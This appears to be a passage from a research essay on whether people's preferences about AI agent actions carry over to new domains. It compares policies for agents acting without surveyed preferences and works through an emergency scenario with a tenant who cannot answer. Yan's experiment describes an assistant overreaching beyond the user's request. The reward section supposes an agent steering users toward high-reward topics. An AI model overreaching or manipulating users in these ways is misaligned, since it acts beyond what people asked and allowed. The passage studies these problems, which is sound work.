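The most direct way to test whether a preference transfers to a new domain is to treat one of the surveyed domains as new. The researcher sets aside all the ratings from that domain, uses the other domains to predict their average, and compares the prediction with the actual average. She repeats this held-out test for each domain.

Eriksson and colleagues left out single scenarios. Leaving out a whole domain is a harder test because no scenarios from that domain remain to learn from. A developer entering a new domain also has no scenarios from it to learn from.

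The four invented averages show how the test works. The simplest rule predicts that the missing domain's average will equal the mean of the other three. A second rule also uses stakes. Suppose a separate group has rated the stakes as 1 for home energy, 2 for social media, 3 for access control and 4 for health support. The researcher plots acceptance against stakes for the three remaining domains, draws the straight line that fits them best, and reads off the value for the missing one.

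| Domain left out | Actual average | Predicted from the mean of the others | Predicted from stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home energy | 2.4 | 1.87 | 2.47 |
| Social media | 2.1 | 1.97 | 2.16 |
| Access control | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Health support | 1.5 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| *Average error* | | *0.33* | *0.15* |

Accounting for stakes more than halves the average error, so in this example the effect of stakes transfers better than the level of acceptance does. The rule is least accurate for health support, where it overestimates acceptance. Health has higher stakes than the other three domains, so the researcher has to extend the line beyond the cases she used to draw it. Developers would face the same problem in a new domain with unusually high stakes, where a mistake would probably do the most harm.

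Even a perfect rule would show some error, because each domain's average depends on which scenarios were chosen. With nine scenarios per domain and *s* = 0.6, that average will typically be off by about 0.2. An average error of 0.15 is therefore about as low as this test could measure, and comparing two rules that both score this well would require more scenarios.

The test is fair only if the researcher chooses the rule before she sees the ratings from the domain she leaves out. With only four domains, a feature can easily match the averages by chance. If she tries stakes, familiarity, privacy and a dozen others, and reports only the best, she has used the left-out domain to choose the rule. A separate group should rate the stakes, so that people's dislike of an action does not affect the ratings used to predict it.

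The researcher also has to decide what counts as a separate domain. If the survey covers both home energy and home security, leaving out only one makes the prediction too easy, because the two are so similar. Leaving out both better imitates entering an unfamiliar domain. If the developer's future users are not the people who took part, she should also set aside some participants and predict their judgements of a domain using only other people's ratings of other domains.

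## How should an agent behave in a domain where nobody was asked?

Predicting a surveyed domain's results from other domains shows how wrong a prediction could be, but an agent in a new domain still has to do something. Its developer may not have time for a survey, because users can connect an agent to new tools faster than researchers can ask about them. The developer could try to predict people's preferences from how risky or dishonest they think an action is, but would have to survey them about that too. Permissions the user has given in other domains may not apply in the new one. The developer therefore needs a policy for acting without knowing what people want, and the main candidates make different assumptions.

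| Policy | What has to hold in the new domain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every consequential action | The developer knows which actions are consequential, and the user can answer | Interruptions and careless approvals |
| Let users set a rule for each kind of action, such as spending money | People judge the same kind of action alike in every domain | Rules that are too broad for some cases |
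| Follow the norms of the agent's role | The role has norms that settle the case | Someone has to work out what the norms are |
| Apply general principles written by an AI company | The model extends the principles as the company intended | Users can't easily foresee what the agent will do |

### Asking every time

Asking the user before acting assumes the least, because the agent doesn't have to guess what the user wants. But the developer still has to decide which actions are important enough to ask about, and the answer can change with the domain. The user also may not be the person the action affects most.

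In Yan's experiment with a simulated travel day, participants who approved or refused each of the assistant's 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds deciding, or about eight seconds per action. At that pace, a user whose agent took 200 consequential actions a day would spend 26 minutes deciding on them.

Asking so often may also make the answers worse. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) warned that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically. A developer who wants people to think about the important requests therefore has to skip some of the others, which means guessing what people in the new domain consider trivial.

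### Rules for each kind of action

Users could avoid many interruptions by deciding in advance what an agent may do. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants did so by choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's request and seven went beyond it (overreach).

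| | Approve every action | An AI model refers some actions | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests for permission | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules reduced interruptions but let more overreach through. After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI model, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved was too small to distinguish from chance, but it might grow over a longer period because people would write the rules only once.

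Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules instead of at random, which is one weakness of the design. Without those recruits, that group shrinks to 16 people, but the gap with those who decided on every action is still 25 points.

Rules that let the assistant act automatically explain little of the overreach. People in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through. Most of their rules were "ask me first", and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who decided on everything. People who objected strongly to an action may have already blocked it with a "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the requests. That could explain part of the higher approval rate, but not why the group as a whole let more overreach through. Yan's data don't show why, but setting a rule may have made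 people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

People sometimes approved of overreach. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, but 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action approved the call. Letting more overreach through is therefore a clear failure only if the user would have objected to those actions.

The rules often fitted individual cases badly. If a user set spending to "never", the assistant would not buy a $25 lounge pass, but it also would not book the $35 airport ride she had requested. If she set it to "do it automatically", the assistant would buy both. Across the group, "never" rules blocked 11 requested actions. A rule that took account of the amount, recipient or purpose might work better.

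Broad categories are only part of the problem, however. Both of the actions that involved reading private information were overreach, so a rule of "never" would have blocked nothing the user needed. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask me first". When the assistant asked those 23 people for permission to read their bank transactions and their private messages, they agreed to 32 of the 46 requests. Choosing "ask me first" was reasonable, because they didn't yet know what the assistant would ask to read, but it gave them little protection.

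These rules assume that the kind of action matters more than the domain, which Yan did not test. Other evidence suggests that the domain matters too. In Wu and colleagues' study of data permissions, every request was about sharing data, yet people gave lasting permission more than twice as often in health and fitness as in finance. A user who set a rule about private information while thinking of her bank account might find it far too strict when booking a hospital appointment.

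An agent in a new domain also has to recognise which kind of action it is about to take. Yan built software in which an AI model sorts an agent's tools into categories by reading their descriptions. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. When the model repeatedly labelled ten deliberately difficult tools, it was inconsistent about the type of action for five of them. Unfamiliar domains are likely to contain more such tools.

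To improve the rules, Yan suggests that an agent could notice when a user always approves messages to one person and offer a rule for that person only. Yan also suggests that, for a reversible action, the agent could show a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels. A countdown would suit starting a wash cycle better than sending a message to a sister.

### Norms for the agent's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that developers should not treat people's preferences as the target. When people rate an AI system's answers, they usually judge how well it did a particular job, such as following instructions, rather than what would be best for the user overall. A model of those ratings can be a reasonable guide to that job but is unlikely to generalise to others. Preferences also change, sometimes because people have adapted to bad conditions. And someone may have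 no settled preference between two options for a survey to discover.

One response is to learn separate preferences for each domain. The paper accepts that this may be adequate for systems with a limited scope, but sees a risk for an agent that works everywhere. Let *R*(*s*, *c*) be the reward an agent gets for producing state *s* in context *c*. Over a series of *T* tasks, the agent would try to maximise the total,

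*U* = *R*(*s*₁, *c*₁) + *R*(*s*₂, *c*₂) + … + *R*(*s*_T, *c*_T)

Suppose an agent earns 0.9 for a typical task in home energy and 0.4 for one in health support. It can then raise its total by steering the user towards questions about her heating and away from questions about her medicine, even if it follows her preferences perfectly within each domain. Preferences collected separately for each domain also don't help in a new one, because nobody has collected any there.

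The paper's alternative is to align an agent with the norms that suit its role. For a general-purpose agent, that means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant recognises how little they know about what someone wants and doesn't extend a preference from one context to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, the assistant helps the person understand it and leaves the decision to them. The assistant also respects other people's interests and the person's deeper values, which can matter more than an immediate request.

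On this view, surveys are still useful, but as evidence about norms, and not every answer has to count equally. The paper suggests giving the people most directly affected by a harm more weight, or sometimes a veto. For example, the developer of an agent that controls a building's doors could give the residents more say than the general public.

The best argument against relying on roles is that a role often doesn't settle what an agent should do in a new domain. People have a fair idea of how a secretary should behave, but nobody has the job of controlling a tenant's lock and heating while monitoring her pulse all night. A developer could compare such an agent to a secretary, a caretaker or a nurse, but each has different norms about entering a home or reading medical notes. To find out which comparison people accept, the developer would have to ask them, which brings back the original problem.

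*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* offers no definitive list of norms and says that society will have to decide on them collectively. Where people have not reached an agreement, developers could use the norms that people would agree to. But then someone has to predict that agreement, presumably from what people have agreed to in other domains.

This reply shows that norms must also transfer, but it doesn't make survey preferences a better target, since a survey can still leave out the people affected, such as the job applicants. The paper also argues that people can agree on a few norms more easily than on a ranking of every outcome, which seems plausible. Experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues support the idea that the role matters, since people's reasons changed when an AI made a company's ethical rules instead of applying them. But the case for role norms is mostly philosophical, and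 these experiments did not test whether norms transfer between domains better than preferences do.

### Principles written by AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published general principles for their models to apply in cases nobody foresaw. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that care includes following the relevant social and professional norms, so the policy of applying general principles overlaps with the previous one.

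Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) generally favours good judgement over strict rules, and keeps firm rules mainly for cases where a mistake would be very serious. One reason is that training a model on a narrow rule, such as one about professional help, can teach it a broader habit.

OpenAI defends having written rules even for very capable models, arguing that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make between values. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate and the model would make all the difficult decisions. OpenAI compares its document to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and so needs interpretation and explicit rulings like those in case law. The document also includes a few examples, usually chosen because they are close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable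 behaviour.

These examples matter for a new domain because they show where a principle stops applying. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new ones because several considerations support the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For instance, if an agent refused to unlock a door for a masked stranger at midnight, the example would not show whether the mask, the hour or the lack of permission was decisive.

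OpenAI accepts that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. An agent trained to ask before unlocking a door might have learned to protect the resident, or simply to keep the door shut until someone replies. Its behaviour would show which of these it had learned only when nobody could reply.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI gave the example of a user who is having difficulties with a colleague. The assistant may suggest what to say, but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. Applied to health support, the same principle would stop an agent from telling a user's sister about missed medicine without the user's agreement. The developer gets this answer without a survey, but only by assuming that a disagreement at work and a missed dose are alike in the way that matters. OpenAI also wrote in that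 version that when a user's goals are unclear, agents should be cautious and minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause.

### How much public input do the principles have?

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the text where they did not. This is better evidence than the company's own opinion, but people who agree with a principle in the situations they have considered can still disagree with how an agent applies it elsewhere. As with any small set of scenarios, asking about more kinds of situation would help, but surveying more people would not fix the problem.

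The rules for agents also don't seem to come from the survey. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list improvements based on public input among the changes made in September 2025, but link the new principles on autonomy and side effects to the release of ChatGPT Agent and related research.

AI might make it cheaper to consult people about each new domain. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget between AI safety priorities. Participants joined a discussion with AI agents, had an agent interview them and represent them in such a discussion, or gave their views to a single AI model that wrote the budget alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, and participants were least satisfied with the single model. Being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction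 between using the single model and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

Representation could also be unequal. In nearly 6,000 discussions with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent had more influence on the result if it was instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. People who knew how to instruct their agents could therefore get more of what they wanted. The agents interviewed people about the topic under discussion, so the study doesn't show whether an agent could represent someone on a topic she had never been asked about.

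### A tenant who does not answer

Imagine a tenant who lives alone in a flat where an AI agent controls the heating and the front-door lock. She has agreed that it may keep the flat warm and let in visitors she has approved. At 2 a.m. on a freezing night, her watch detects a hard fall and calls an ambulance. The heating is off. The agent asks whether she is all right, but she doesn't answer. A neighbour rings the bell and says he heard a crash. The paramedics are ten minutes away, and the agent has access to a health diary that lists her medicines.

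The four policies weren't written for this case, so the table gives one reasonable reading of each. It assumes that the tenant has set all four of Yan's rules to "ask me first" and that actions outside the four kinds go ahead automatically, as in the experiment. The last column uses the October 2025 version of OpenAI's principles.

| | Ask every time | Rules by kind of action | Norms of a personal assistant | OpenAI's 2025 principles |
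|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the heating | Wait | Act | Act | Act |
| Let the paramedics in | Wait | Act | Act | Wait |
| Let the neighbour in now | Wait | Act | Unclear | Wait |
| Tell the paramedics about her medicines | Wait | Wait | Probably act | Wait |

The agent that asks every time does nothing when no one replies, because it treats silence as a refusal. The people who told the Collective Intelligence Project that they preferred an AI that asks first, even if it is slower, were probably imagining a user who could reply. Asking is cautious when waiting does no harm, but here waiting may do more harm than any of the actions, and the paramedics may have to break down the door.

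Rules based on the kind of action produce the strangest result. The agent opens the door to anyone who rings, because opening a door is not spending, sending, deleting or reading. But it won't tell the paramedics which medicines the tenant takes, because that requires reading private information and she can't answer its request for permission. A fifth rule for controlling physical devices would cover the door, but would put the heating and the lock under the same setting. Yan's software asks the user whenever no rule applies, so here it would leave the paramedics outside.

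Under role norms, the answer depends on whose assistant the agent is. A personal assistant with access to the diary would probably give the paramedics the list of medicines. If the landlord supplied the agent, a better comparison might be a caretaker, who would let the paramedics in but shouldn't read a tenant's diary. Neither comparison settles what to do about the neighbour, who might be able to help before the ambulance arrives but might also have caused the crash.

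OpenAI's 2025 principles allow the heating, because the tenant has agreed to it and can easily turn it off. They don't allow the agent to admit the paramedics, since she hasn't approved them as visitors. OpenAI permitted no exceptions to the agreed limits, even when exceeding them seemed to be in the user's best interest. The greater emphasis on judgement in OpenAI's 2026 version, and in Anthropic's constitution, suggests that the agent should let the paramedics in. However, a burglar posing as a paramedic could more easily deceive an agent that makes exceptions.

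Much of this disagreement would disappear if the agent had also asked the tenant during setup: "If you can't answer in an emergency, who may come in, and what may I tell them?" Answering would take her less than a minute, and the developer would not have to predict anything about her from other domains. But this only works for emergencies that somebody thought of in advance.

For the rest, the agent could compare the harm of acting wrongly with the harm of waiting. It can turn on the heating at once, since a mistake would do little harm. It should probably open the door to the paramedics if the ambulance service confirms who they are. It could speak to the neighbour through the doorbell and pass on what he heard while it waits for them. These choices still assume that people in the new domain care about stakes and reversibility, but not that they care exactly as much as people elsewhere or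 accept agents as readily.
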